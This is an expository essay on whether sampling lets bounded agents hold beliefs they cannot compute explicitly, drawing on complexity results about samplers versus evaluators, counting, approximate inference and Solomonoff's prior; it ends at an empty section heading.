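# Whether sampling lets bounded agents represent beliefs they cannot write out explicitly

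## Tables, evaluators and samplers: three ways to hold a distribution

A probability distribution gives every possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. Philosophers and psychologists use distributions to describe belief. Someone who gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7 has a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.7 that it will rain. It is easy to take this description literally when the only outcomes are rain and no rain, but much harder when there are trillions, because the person has limited time and memory. A bounded agent is one with limited computing time, memory or random bits, which are the coin flips that any randomized procedure needs.

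A deck of 52 cards can lie in 52! orders (52 × 51 × 50 and so on down to 1), which is about 8 × 10⁶⁷, and after a fair shuffle every order is equally likely. Nobody could write out this distribution as a table with one row per order. The Earth contains roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms, so a table with one row on every atom would still leave out nearly all the orders.

Yet this is about as simple as a distribution gets. The probability of a particular order is 1/52! if each of the 52 cards appears exactly once, and 0 otherwise. Drawing an order is no harder. A sampler picks one of the 52 positions at random and swaps its card with the card in the last position. It then picks one of the first 51 positions at random, swaps its card with the card in the 51st, and continues this way down to the second position. After these 51 steps, every order is equally likely.

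The same distribution can be represented by a table, which lists each outcome with its probability; an evaluator, an algorithm that takes an outcome and returns its probability; or a sampler, an algorithm that turns random bits into outcomes with the right frequencies. An agent with an evaluator represents the distribution explicitly, in the sense that it can compute the probability of a given outcome. A sampler instead returns an outcome, such as a shuffled deck of cards, without its probability.

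### A sampler is a function of random bits

The formal definitions go back to *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994), which calls the sampler a generator. Outcomes are strings of n bits, which can encode a deck order, a picture or a sentence. The evaluator is a circuit that takes such a string and outputs its probability in binary. The generator is a circuit that takes r random bits and outputs an n-bit outcome. The same input always gives the same output, so all the randomness comes from the input. The probability of an outcome is the share of input strings that produce it.

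Suppose a sampler has three random input bits, a, b and c, and two output bits. The first output is 1 if a or b is 1, and the second is 1 if b or c is 1. Of the eight equally likely inputs, 000 produces 00, 001 produces 01, 100 produces 10, and the other five produce 11, so 11 has probability 5/8. Neither that number nor the correlation between the outputs is written in the circuit. Each output is 1 with probability 3/4, so if they were independent, 11 would have probability 9/16. Its actual probability is slightly higher because both outputs depend on b.

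A sampler that always uses r coin flips gives each outcome a probability equal to a whole number divided by 2ʳ. A perfectly fair shuffle gives each ordering of a deck probability 1/52!, which cannot be written in that form. A sampler that shuffles a deck must therefore either flip extra coins on some runs or have a small error.

The usual measure of such errors is total variation distance. For two distributions D and D′, take the difference between the two probabilities of each outcome, ignore the signs, add up the differences and halve the sum:

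TV(D, D′) = ½ Σ |D(y) − D′(y)|

The result runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcome in common. Without the half, it is the L1 distance, the form Kearns and colleagues wrote down. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time are 0.1 apart. Someone who sees a single flip and guesses which coin produced it can be right at most 55% of the time.

Three hundred random bits are plenty for the deck. If the designer of the sampler spreads the 2³⁰⁰ possible inputs as evenly as possible over the orders, the distance from a fair shuffle is below 10⁻²³, too small for any card player to notice. But a sampler can be very close to fair and still be completely wrong about one rare outcome. A sampler that never deals one particular order, and shares that order's probability among the rest, is only 1/52! away from a fair shuffle.

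### Converting one form into another

An agent with unlimited computing power needs only one of the two algorithms, because it can build the other. Tewari (2025), in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?*, gives both conversions. To get an evaluator from a sampler g, run g on every possible input and count how often the outcome x appears:

p(x) = (number of r-bit strings b with g(b) = x) ÷ 2ʳ

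An agent with an evaluator can sample by putting the outcomes in a fixed order and drawing a random number u between 0 and 1. It then goes down the list adding up probabilities, and outputs the outcome at which the running total first passes u. An outcome with probability 0.2 takes up a fifth of the line from 0 to 1, so u falls there a fifth of the time. The agent can also use rejection sampling, in which it proposes an outcome at random, keeps it with a chance proportional to its probability, and otherwise tries again. Making a table is no harder, since the agent can run the evaluator on every outcome and write down the answers.

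The first conversion takes eight runs for the three-bit circuit and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300-bit shuffler. In the other direction, an agent that went through the list of deck orders would pass about 4 × 10⁶⁷ of them on average before reaching the one to output. The deck causes no trouble because it happens to have shortcuts in both directions. Other distributions may have a shortcut in only one direction, and then it matters a great deal which form a bounded agent has, though it never matters for an unbounded agent.

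Generative AI models show the same asymmetry. A generative adversarial network turns random noise into an output such as a picture of a face, but offers no way to compute the probability of that face. Diffusion models, which start from noise and clean it up step by step, also produce good samples, but Tewari notes that computing their probabilities is typically intractable. Variational autoencoders give a lower bound on the probability. Autoregressive models, the design behind virtually all large language models, support both sampling and evaluation because they build an output piece by piece and compute a probability for each piece.

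### Polynomial time, NP and counting

Complexity theory studies whether such a shortcut exists. It classifies problems by how the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the input size, n. An algorithm is efficient, or runs in polynomial time, if its number of steps grows at most as a fixed power of n, such as n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while the exponential 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP contains those where every yes answer has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, even if the proof is hard to find. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on his blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, one for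 each pair, but Fortnow writes that nobody knows a significantly faster way to find such a group than trying all the groups.

Every problem in P is also in NP. The conjecture that NP also contains problems outside P is often regarded as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*. It was still open in December 2026. Fortnow believes the conjecture but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, whether by a person or a machine.

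The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem, such as counting how many groups of 300 mutual friends there are. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, since a count above zero means that one does.

One run of the sampler checks whether a given string of r random bits produces the outcome x, so counting the strings that do is a #P problem. Dividing that count by 2ʳ gives the probability of x. If every #P problem could be solved in polynomial time, every efficient sampler would have an efficient evaluator, and the difference between the two would hardly matter to a bounded agent.

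Nobody has found such algorithms or ruled them out, although two results in the autumn of 2026 addressed closely related questions. In October OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to decide whether a logical formula has a solution. The new algorithm also counts the solutions, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Its running time grows more slowly than any true exponential but faster than any polynomial. In November Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The proof shows that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications can produce the permanent, a sum over the entries of a matrix that is as hard to compute as anything in #P. But ordinary computers can do more than add and multiply, so the status of #P remains unknown, as Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's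 *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Claims that a distribution has an efficient sampler and no efficient evaluator therefore still rest on a widely held conjecture.

### What "cannot write out" can mean

The claim that an agent cannot write out its beliefs may be about storage. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in 1986 that a mind ready to update on any evidence needs probabilities for a vast number of combinations of propositions, which leads to a "combinatorial explosion". Thomas Icard's *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity* illustrates the problem with a room that may or may not contain a chair, a lamp, a window, a sink and a stove. There are 32 possible rooms and 80 conditional probabilities to ask about, such as the chance of a chair given a window. With 40 items, there are over a trillion possible rooms.

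These numbers rule out only a table. Icard's example is a network of five nodes, whose ten connection weights determine all 80 conditional probabilities. The deck of cards would need a far larger table than the furniture, but its evaluator can be described in one sentence.

The claim that no efficient evaluator exists is much stronger, because it covers every possible algorithm. Kearns and colleagues proved it for certain samplers made of OR gates, much like the three-bit circuit above, assuming that the hardest problems in #P have no efficient algorithm. Naor's *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* describes a class of distributions that are instead harder to sample from than to evaluate.

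These results also describe how the required resources grow with input size, so we can conclude little from them about a single brain or machine of fixed size. Fortnow similarly points out that P and NP could be equal through an algorithm too slow to use, or unequal even though existing software handles the problems people have in practice well.

An agent may also lack access to its probabilities, and so be unable to report them, however it represents them. Icard cites experiments in which people gave different answers to the same question on different occasions and did not notice. They could hardly have described the frequencies of their own answers. But that doesn't show what produced the answers, since a brain could contain an efficient evaluator whose output never reaches speech. Conversely, an agent may readily state a number that has little to do with how it samples or acts.

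It matters which of these a piece of evidence is about. Complexity proofs deal with evaluators and imply nothing about what an agent can say. Experiments on people and language models mostly compare what the subjects report with what they do, and could not show that no efficient evaluator exists. The theory of finite memory also deals with storage, but there the agent usually lacks room for its own past observations.

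### Belief as a tendency to sample

Icard proposes that a person's subjective probability for an event is roughly the proportion of times the person's internal model of the world would produce that event if it ran repeatedly. On this view, a credence of 0.7 in rain is the model's tendency to produce rain in about seven runs out of ten, and the number 0.7 need not be stored anywhere. If so, a bounded agent might have credences that it could never compute.

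Sampling lets a bounded agent represent beliefs it cannot write out explicitly only if there is a distribution that the agent can sample within its limits but cannot evaluate within them. The samples must also function as beliefs, which requires at least that they change with the evidence and help guide the agent's actions.

Sampling might not let bounded agents represent beliefs they cannot write out explicitly, for several reasons. A deterministic rule might do everything the sampler does with about as much computation, in which case chance adds nothing. The few samples an agent can draw might give it too little information to act on. Or a system might produce samples with the right frequencies without having any belief. Icard illustrates sampling with Francis Galton's box, in which pebbles fall into slots in proportions close to a normal curve. The box is a good sampler, but no one thinks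 it has a belief about where the next pebble will land.

Even if sampling lets bounded agents represent beliefs they cannot write out explicitly, it would leave out some beliefs. Icard thinks it very likely that P and NP are different, and says this belief comes from expert opinion and the mathematical evidence, not from imagining more scenarios in which they differ than scenarios in which they are the same.

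## Distributions that are easy to sample and hard to evaluate

A sampler tosses four coins, c1 to c4, and writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails. It feeds the results into three OR gates, which output "c1 or c2", "c2 or c3" and "c3 or c4". Of the 16 equally likely combinations of heads and tails, 8 make all three gates output 1, so the outcome 111 has probability 8/16.

Now draw the coins as four dots in a row, and each gate as a line between the two coins it reads. All three gates output 1 exactly when every line has heads on at least one end. Graph theorists call a set of dots that touches every line a vertex cover, and the row of four dots has eight of them. The same construction works for any graph. With a coin for each of the n dots and an OR gate for each line,

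P(all ones) = (number of vertex covers) ÷ 2ⁿ

The sampler needs n coin flips and one gate per line, while an evaluator has to count vertex covers. Counting them is easy when the coins are in a row, because each count is the sum of the previous two (5 for three coins, 8 for four, 13 for five). But nobody knows an efficient method for general graphs. Counting vertex covers is #P-complete, so an efficient algorithm for it would give one for every problem in #P.

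### Learning a sampler without learning the probabilities

In this example, the probability of all ones for any one graph is a single number, which an evaluator could store. Kearns and colleagues closed this loophole with one circuit for each n that covers every graph on n dots. Besides the n ordinary coins, the circuit has a "switch" coin for each pair of dots. For each pair, one output shows the switch, and another is 1 if the switch or either of the pair's ordinary coins is 1. The line between two dots is included when their switch is 0 and effectively left out when it is 1, because the OR gate then outputs 1 whatever the ordinary coins do.

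Each graph then corresponds to one outcome, in which the switches are 0 on the graph's lines and 1 elsewhere, and all the OR gates output 1. The probability of that outcome is the probability of those switch settings multiplied by the share of possible coin-toss results that are vertex covers. With four dots there are six switches, so the outcome for the row of dots has probability 1/64 × 8/16 = 1/128. Anyone with an evaluator for this one circuit could count the vertex covers of any graph on n dots.

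Distributions made by OR gates with up to three inputs therefore have no polynomial-size evaluators, unless polynomial-size circuits can solve every #P problem. The assumption that they cannot is slightly stronger than the usual one about polynomial-time algorithms, because it also rules out small circuits that nobody could find.

Kearns and colleagues were mainly interested in learning. Their learner sees independent outcomes from an unknown distribution D and has to produce a sampler or an evaluator for a distribution D′ close to it. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

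KL(D‖D′) = Σ D(y) log₂ [D(y) ÷ D′(y)]

This is the average number of extra bits per outcome needed to compress data from D with a code designed for D′ instead of one designed for D. A class of distributions is efficiently learnable with a generator if some algorithm can output a generator with divergence below any chosen ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, in time polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ. Learnability with an evaluator is defined the same way, except that the algorithm must output an evaluator.

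Kearns and colleagues found an algorithm that recovers a perfect sampler for OR gates with few inputs. A gate outputs 0 only if all its coins land tails. In the four-coin circuit, the first gate is 0 a quarter of the time, so it must read two coins. The first and second gates are both 0 an eighth of the time, so they read three coins between them and share one. The first and third are both 0 a sixteenth of the time, so they share none. The algorithm applies this reasoning to larger groups of gates and rebuilds the circuit one gate at a time.

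A bounded agent could therefore watch the outcomes, work out the exact mechanism, write out the circuit in full and reproduce every correlation, and still have no efficient way to compute the probability of an outcome it had just produced.

If the OR gates are replaced with parity gates, which output 1 when an odd number of their inputs are 1, the same sort of learner gets both a sampler and an evaluator. Each output bit is then either a fresh coin flip or a fixed sum (mod 2) of earlier bits. With ℓ fresh flips, every outcome in which those sums hold has probability 1/2^ℓ, and all others have probability 0.

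An efficient evaluator can also exist even when the agent cannot find it. Kearns and colleagues built an example from a number N, the product of two secret primes. Some numbers, called residues, leave the same remainder as a perfect square when divided by N. The distribution produces a random residue with probability r, and otherwise a random non-residue of a fixed type. Someone who knows the primes can tell the two kinds apart and compute the probabilities. Cryptographers assume nobody can do this efficiently without the primes.

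But an agent can sample from this distribution by keeping a list of the numbers it has seen. It picks one at random and multiplies it by a random square, which gives a new number that is a residue exactly when the listed one is. If 70% of the numbers on the list are residues, 70% of the samples will be too, though the agent can't tell which ones. The list takes more memory as the required accuracy rises, and Kearns and colleagues conjecture that any efficient learner's sampler must also keep growing.

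### Choosing the question and the answer together

A sampler often has an advantage over an evaluator because it can choose what to produce. Take a function f with a one-bit answer, and consider the distribution of pairs (x, f(x)) for random x. An evaluator for this distribution can be used to compute f(x) for any given x by comparing the probabilities of (x, 0) and (x, 1), so if f is hard to learn, the evaluator is too. Pirnay, Sweke and colleagues (2022) make this argument precise in *A super-polynomial quantum-classical separation for density modelling*, and note that a sampler for the pairs is not necessarily hard to learn. The sampler never has to give f(x) for an x that someone else has picked.

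Parity gives the cleanest case. The task is to output n random bits followed by their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The obvious method is to draw the bits and then compute the parity. Viola (2010), in *The complexity of distributions*, describes a quicker one that Babai, and Boppana and Lagarias, found in 1987. Draw random bits r1 to rn and output

r1, r1 ⊕ r2, r2 ⊕ r3, …, rn−1 ⊕ rn, rn

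where ⊕ ("xor") gives 1 if its two inputs differ. If the random bits are 1, 0, 0, the output is 1, 1, 0, 0, and the last bit is indeed the parity of 110. This always works because each r affects exactly two outputs, so the total number of ones is even. The first n outputs are uniformly random, since every choice of the r's gives a different string.

Each output bit depends on at most two random bits, so a parallel machine can produce the whole string in one step, however long it is. Computing the parity of a given string is much harder for such a machine. A constant-depth circuit, which has a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates, needs exponentially many gates to compute parity. *Symmetric Distributions from Shallow Circuits* (2025) describes this result as one of the most celebrated in complexity theory. An evaluator for the pairs would have to compute parity, because the probability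 is 1/2ⁿ if the last bit is correct and 0 if it is wrong. An agent limited to a fixed number of parallel steps can therefore sample this distribution but not evaluate it. The proof needs no unproved assumption. The result does not apply to an ordinary computer, which can compute the parity by reading the string once.

A similar example from cryptography assumes that one-way permutations exist. A one-way permutation f rearranges the n-bit strings in a way that is easy to compute and hard to undo. An agent that picks y first and outputs (f(y), y) produces a string paired with its preimage without having to find y from f(y). Evaluating the probability of a given pair is also easy, since the agent only has to compute f(y) and check that it matches the first string. The agent can therefore both sample and evaluate this distribution, but it still cannot complete a pair when given only the first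 string.

*Sampling Permutations with Cell Probes is Hard* (2025) states as a general rule that sampling a function's input-output pairs is never harder than computing the function, and is sometimes dramatically easier. However, Viola proved that if each output bit depends on a bounded number of random bits, the samples stay a fixed distance away from the uniform distribution over strings with exactly half ones, no matter how many random bits the sampler uses in total. Constant-depth circuits are stronger samplers, but even they cannot sample random codewords from a good error-correcting code.

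### Random perfect matchings and the permanent

Suppose there are n workers and n jobs, and each worker is qualified for some of the jobs. A perfect matching gives every worker a different job that they are qualified for. If all N perfect matchings are equally likely, each has probability 1/N. An evaluator can easily check whether an assignment is a perfect matching, so the only other thing it needs to compute the assignment's probability is N.

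To write N as a formula, make a matrix A with a 1 in row i and column j if worker i can do job j, and a 0 otherwise. Then N is the permanent of A:

per(A) = Σ a(1, σ(1)) × a(2, σ(2)) × … × a(n, σ(n))

The sum runs over every way σ of giving the n workers n different jobs. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that computing the permanent is #P-complete. If the qualifications form a graph that can be drawn without crossing lines, Kasteleyn's algorithm from 1961 counts the matchings in about n³ operations, but the best general method takes about 2ⁿ operations.

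*A Polynomial-Time Approximation Algorithm for the Permanent of a Matrix* (Jerrum, Sinclair and Vigoda, 2004) gives a sampler that works for every graph. It moves at random between assignments that either are perfect or leave one worker and one job unmatched. If the current assignment is perfect, the sampler separates a random pair. Otherwise, it either matches the unmatched worker with the unmatched job or moves a worker to another job, leaving a different worker or job unmatched. After enough moves, the current assignment is almost independent of the starting point, and the sampler outputs it if it is perfect.

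Incomplete assignments can vastly outnumber perfect ones. In one family of graphs, each graph has a single perfect matching, but the number of ways to leave one particular worker and job unmatched doubles each time the graph grows by one unit. Jerrum and colleagues therefore weighted each incomplete assignment according to which worker and job are left over, choosing the weights to make every such pair equally likely. Perfect matchings then make up at least about one in 4n² of the sampled states. The right weights are ratios of unknown counts, so the algorithm estimates them by starting with every worker qualified for every job and gradually phasing out the pairings that the real graph lacks.

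The algorithm samples from a distribution as close to uniform as desired, in polynomial time. It is still impractical, because it takes about n¹⁰ steps, including the estimate of N, or 10²⁰ steps for a hundred workers.

Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP concerns algebraic circuits, which only add and multiply. It shows that a circuit computing the permanent of an n × n matrix must have size at least 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)), where Ω hides a constant factor. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds grow only slightly faster than any polynomial. If the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithm is base 2, Anthropic's bound for n = 1,000 is about 3 million operations, while the best known method takes around 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

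The bounds do not apply to ordinary computers. An algebraic circuit has to be right for every matrix of numbers, while counting matchings involves only matrices of zeros and ones. Fortnow shows in Computational Complexity how different the two settings can be. Deciding whether a two-layer AND-OR circuit ever outputs "true" is NP-complete, but a randomized algorithm can efficiently decide whether an algebraic circuit computes anything other than zero. Aaronson raised his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95% to 96% after the proofs, which seems about right for such indirect evidence.

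### When a sampler gives approximate probabilities

An agent rarely needs an exact probability. Mark Jerrum, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani proved in 1986 that, for the large family of self-reducible problems, an efficient near-uniform sampler exists exactly when an efficient approximate counter does. In a self-reducible problem, fixing one piece of a solution leaves a smaller problem of the same kind. Perfect matching of workers to jobs is an example, because assigning one worker a job leaves a smaller matching problem.

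To get from samples to a count, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. Draw many random matchings and find the job that worker 1 gets most often. Call the share of draws with that job p₁.
2. Give worker 1 that job and remove both from the graph.
3. Draw matchings from the smaller graph, and find worker 2's most frequent job and its share p₂.
4. Continue until every worker has a job.

The procedure ends with one particular matching. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of drawing it is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. That chance is also 1/N, so N is 1 divided by the product. If each of three workers can do any of three jobs, the shares are about 1/3, 1/2 and 1, so the estimate is N ≈ 6, which is the correct number.

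The method works because none of the shares is tiny. With k workers left, the next worker's most frequent job has a share of at least 1/k, so a moderate number of draws is enough to estimate it well. For 20 workers, about 20,000 draws per worker, or 400,000 in total, keep the typical error in N just under 10%, even though there may be more than 10¹⁸ matchings.

Conversely, an agent with an approximate counter can use the same chain to sample matchings. It estimates, for each job, how many matchings give that job to worker 1, picks one of the jobs for that worker with probability proportional to those counts, and goes on to worker 2. It can correct the small errors from these estimates by rejecting some of the sampled matchings.

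For perfect matchings, then, sampling is easier than exact evaluation, but an agent that can sample them can also estimate the probability of any matching to within 1%, which is as much precision as most beliefs need. This seriously limits the idea that samplers hold beliefs that evaluators cannot. The estimate still depends on randomness, because it comes from sampling. Finding an equally accurate deterministic algorithm for the permanent was a "fundamental open problem" as of May 2025, according to Oveis Gharan (2025) in *Applications of SR Distributions*.

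This result does not cover the OR-gate circuit, even though vertex covers are also self-reducible. To estimate the number of vertex covers this way, an agent needs random vertex covers, which are the coin tosses that lead to the all-ones outcome. Running the circuit forwards rarely produces one if the graph is large and has many lines. De, Diakonikolas and Servedio (2012) proved in *Inverse problems in approximate uniform generation* that, if certain digital signature schemes are secure, no efficient algorithm can learn to produce random vertex covers from examples for every graph.

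Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient inference of interventional distributions*, found a case where approximation fails outright. A Bayesian network is a list of variables in which each one depends at random on a few earlier ones. An agent can sample from the network by drawing each variable in order, and can compute the probability of a complete list of values by multiplying one factor per variable. But an agent usually cares about only some of the variables. It can still sample those by running the whole network and ignoring the rest, whereas computing their probability would require summing over every possible combination of values for the ignored variables.

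Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked for much less than the exact sum. Their evaluator only had to approximate, to within a small percentage, the probabilities of some distribution close to the right one. They proved that no efficient algorithm can turn every network and choice of variables into such an evaluator, unless every problem in a class called SZK has an efficient randomized algorithm. SZK contains problems, such as whether two graphs are the same apart from their labels, where a prover can convince someone of the answer while revealing almost nothing else. The result holds even if each variable depends on at most two others. It is better evidence for the sampling view than the permanent is, because it concerns a common kind of belief, about part of a larger model, and a standard of accuracy that a bounded agent might care about.

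### Distributions that are easy to evaluate and hard to sample

Some distributions are easy to evaluate but hard to sample. Tewari explains that in the distributions Naor constructed, anyone can compute the probability of any outcome from public information, but generating a new outcome requires inverting a cryptographic function. Similarly, anyone with the public key can check the signature on a document, but only the holder of the secret key can produce one. An efficient sampler exists, since the key holder has it, but the learner has no feasible way to find it.

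Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Samplability makes learning easier*, study a more extreme possibility, in which no small sampler exists at all. A sampler for a large set H of n-bit strings can always memorize a few members of H and output those. The set is "evasive" if, apart from a limited number of memorized strings, the outputs of any efficient sampler almost never land in H. Blanc and colleagues proved that large evasive sets exist. They conjecture that some of them also have an efficient membership test, which would imply P ≠ NP. The uniform distribution over such a set would have a small evaluator, because it only has to test whether a string belongs to H and, if so, return one stored number. But any small sampler would approximate the distribution very badly.

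This may not be a serious problem for an agent that relies on sampling. Blanc and colleagues point out that if computers can efficiently simulate every physical process, every distribution that arises in practice has an efficient sampler, which simulates the process that produces the data. No similar argument guarantees an efficient evaluator. Blanc and colleagues also construct a class of functions that takes exponentially many examples to learn if the examples can come from any distribution, but only polynomially many if they come from an efficient sampler. The functions are complicated only on an evasive set. An efficient sampler produces few members of this set with any regularity, so the learner can memorize the answers for those.

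### What the proofs assume

| Distribution | Sampling | Evaluating | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR gates | One layer of gates | No polynomial-size evaluator | Polynomial-size circuits cannot solve every #P problem |
| Residues with secret primes | Learnable from examples | An evaluator exists, but no efficient learner finds it | Residues are hard to recognize without the primes |
| Bits with their parity | Constant-depth circuit | Impossible for small constant-depth circuits | None |
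| Perfect matchings | Nearly uniform in polynomial time | Easy approximately, #P-complete exactly | Some #P problem has no polynomial-time algorithm |
| Part of a Bayesian network | Run the network | No efficient way to build even an approximate evaluator | Some SZK problem has no efficient randomized algorithm |
| Naor's distributions | Infeasible | Efficient | A cryptographic function is hard to invert |

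Only the parity result is unconditional. The stronger results rely on assumptions because of a theorem Larry Stockmeyer proved in the 1980s, which shows that an efficient algorithm for NP problems could be used to approximate any #P count efficiently to within a small percentage. If P equalled NP, every efficient sampler would therefore have an efficient approximate evaluator, so an unconditional proof that some efficient sampler lacks one would also prove P ≠ NP. Exact evaluators could remain infeasible even if P equalled NP, since counting may be harder than deciding.

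The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis leaves all of these assumptions standing, but it does change what "hard" can mean. The hypothesis said that deciding whether certain logical formulas have a solution takes at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c above zero. The vertex covers of a graph are the solutions of a formula of this kind, with one variable per dot and the condition "x or y" for each line. OpenAI's algorithm counts the solutions in roughly

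2^O(n log log n ÷ √log n)

steps, as Computational Complexity reports, so it also evaluates the all-ones outcome of the OR-gate sampler. Nobody can now say that such an evaluator must take truly exponential time.

The gain is only theoretical at any realistic size. If the constant hidden in the O is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent is still n at n = 65,536, so the algorithm is no faster than trying every sequence of coin tosses. The exponent falls to n/2 only at n = 2²⁵⁶, which is far more coins than the Earth has atoms. The algorithm helps even less with the permanent, because the natural formula for perfect matchings has a variable for each possible pairing, up to n² in all, and the resulting bound is worse than the old 2ⁿ. Fortnow notes that translating the travelling salesman problem into a formula also adds too many variables.

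### Solomonoff's universal prior

A similar gap exists for agents with no limits on time or memory. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior for predicting any sequence of bits. Feed coin flips to a universal computer as its program, and let M(x) be the probability that the output starts with the string x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

The sum runs over the programs p whose output starts with x, excluding any that extend another such program, and |p| is the length of p in bits. A 100-bit program that prints 0101… forever adds 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to the probability of every string that begins that sequence, even one a million bits long. Fair coin flips would produce that million-bit string with probability only 2^(−1,000,000). The prior therefore favours sequences with short descriptions.

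The definition of M describes how to sample from it: flip coins to generate a program, run it and read the output. But no algorithm can compute M(x), the probability that the output is x. An agent can approach M(x) from below by running more and more programs and adding 2^(−|p|) each time a program p prints x. It never knows how much is still missing, because a program that has printed nothing after a billion steps may yet print x. For the same reason, it cannot reliably estimate M(x) by counting how often x appears in repeated runs.

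A bounded agent could make its distribution computable by stopping each run after T steps. The original gap between sampling time and evaluation time would then return, because a single sample takes at most T steps while the obvious evaluator has to try up to 2^T programs.

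## What an agent can find out by drawing from its own sampler

An agent can estimate the chance of rain tomorrow by drawing many versions of tomorrow from its sampler and counting the rainy ones. This works even if the agent has no evaluator, but some questions take far more draws than others.

### How many draws an estimate takes

Suppose the sampler produces rain with probability p, and a share p̂ of n independent draws are rainy. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that

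P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

The agent chooses the error ε that it can tolerate and the chance δ of missing by more than that. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives 2nε² = ln(2/δ), so

n = ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

For an estimate within 0.05 with 95% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05, and n is 738. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes 25 times as many draws, because ε is squared. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% while keeping the error at 0.05 only about doubles the number of draws, to 1,521.

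The number of possible outcomes does not appear in the formula. Estimating the chance that a coin lands heads takes 738 draws, and so does estimating the chance that a shuffled deck has two aces side by side, even though the deck has vastly more possible outcomes.

An agent can also reuse its draws. If it fixes a million yes-or-no questions in advance and wants every answer within 0.05, with 95% confidence in the whole set, it must divide δ by a million. Since n depends only on the logarithm of δ, 3,501 draws are enough. A few thousand stored draws can therefore answer many of the questions an evaluator could, as long as they are about fairly common events.

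### Rare events

The chance of missing a one-in-a-million event in all of n draws is (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ. An agent needs about 3 million draws to have a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once. With 738 draws, it would almost certainly never see the event and would estimate its probability as 0. That estimate is well within 0.05 of the truth, so Hoeffding's guarantee holds, but the agent would give the same estimate for a one-in-a-billion event.

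Hoeffding's bound concerns additive error, the distance between the estimate and the true probability. Relative error is that distance as a percentage of the true probability. To estimate a small probability to within 10%, with 95% confidence, an agent has to see the event about 384 times. For a one-in-a-million event, that takes about 384 million draws.

For the OR-gate circuit of a large graph with many lines, an estimate of 0 for the all-ones outcome is well within 0.05 of its true probability, but it is useless for counting vertex covers. The chain of shares used to count perfect matchings avoids this problem.

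### Drawing in the light of evidence

An agent also has to update its beliefs when it gets evidence. The simplest way to do this with a sampler is rejection sampling, in which the agent keeps drawing until an outcome fits the evidence. *Towards common-sense reasoning via conditional simulation* (Freer, Roy and Tenenbaum, 2012) gives the example of drawing a whole number from 1 to 180 and keeping it only if it is divisible by 2, 3 and 5. One number in 30 passes, so the agent needs 30 tries on average. The result is equally likely to be 30, 60, 90, 120, 150 or 180, which is the correct conditional distribution.

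Their larger example is a toy medical model with invented numbers. It draws a patient's diseases from a list of 11, then draws which of 7 symptoms those diseases cause. The model needs only 95 probabilities. Yet each disease and symptom may be present, absent or unknown, so a doctor could ask about 387 million different sets of findings, and the same sampler handles all of them.

When a patient has a fever and a sore neck, the agent can estimate the probability of influenza from the simulated patients who have both symptoms. About 3.5% of simulated patients have both, so the agent has to simulate about 28 patients to get one match. Influenza affects 8% of all simulated patients and about 48% of the matches. To estimate that 48% to within 5 percentage points, the agent needs 738 matches, or about 21,000 simulated patients.

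The average number of tries per match is 1 divided by the probability of the evidence, so it grows quickly as evidence accumulates. Ten independent observations that each had a one-in-ten chance would take an average of ten billion tries per match, and most people make more than ten observations a day.

Freer and colleagues accordingly use rejection sampling to define the right answer, and expect practical systems to reach it by faster methods such as Markov chain Monte Carlo. These methods start from an outcome that fits the evidence and keep making small random changes to it. In the Metropolis algorithm, the agent proposes a change from x to x′ and accepts it with probability

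min(1, P(x′) ÷ P(x))

If the agent rejects the change, it stays at x for another step. The share of time it spends at each outcome approaches that outcome's probability if it is as likely to propose a change as its reverse and can reach every outcome from every other. For the patient above, "influenza only" is 42 times as likely as "no listed disease", so the agent always accepts a move from no listed disease to influenza and accepts the reverse move one time in 42.

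The agent needs only the ratio of two probabilities here, so it never has to compute the probability of the evidence. But a sampler alone doesn't give it that ratio. One solution is to change the sampler's random input bits instead of its outcomes. All the input strings are equally likely, so the agent can accept any change that still produces the evidence.

The other difficulty is slow mixing. Suppose two explanations are equally likely, but every path between them goes through an intermediate state with a probability of one in a million. Crossing from one to the other takes on the order of a million steps. An agent that stops after ten thousand will probably have seen only one explanation, and will be nearly certain of it when it should give each a probability of 50%. Jerrum and colleagues designed their weights for incomplete matchings to prevent this.

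No method avoids such traps in every case, unless NP problems can be solved efficiently. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that estimating conditional probabilities in Bayesian networks is NP-hard for any guaranteed additive error below 0.5. An agent can guarantee an error of at most 0.5 by always answering "0.5". This is a serious problem for the idea that samplers hold beliefs, because a Bayesian network is easy to sample without evidence, but conditioning on evidence can make sampling hard.

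### Conditional probabilities that no algorithm can compute

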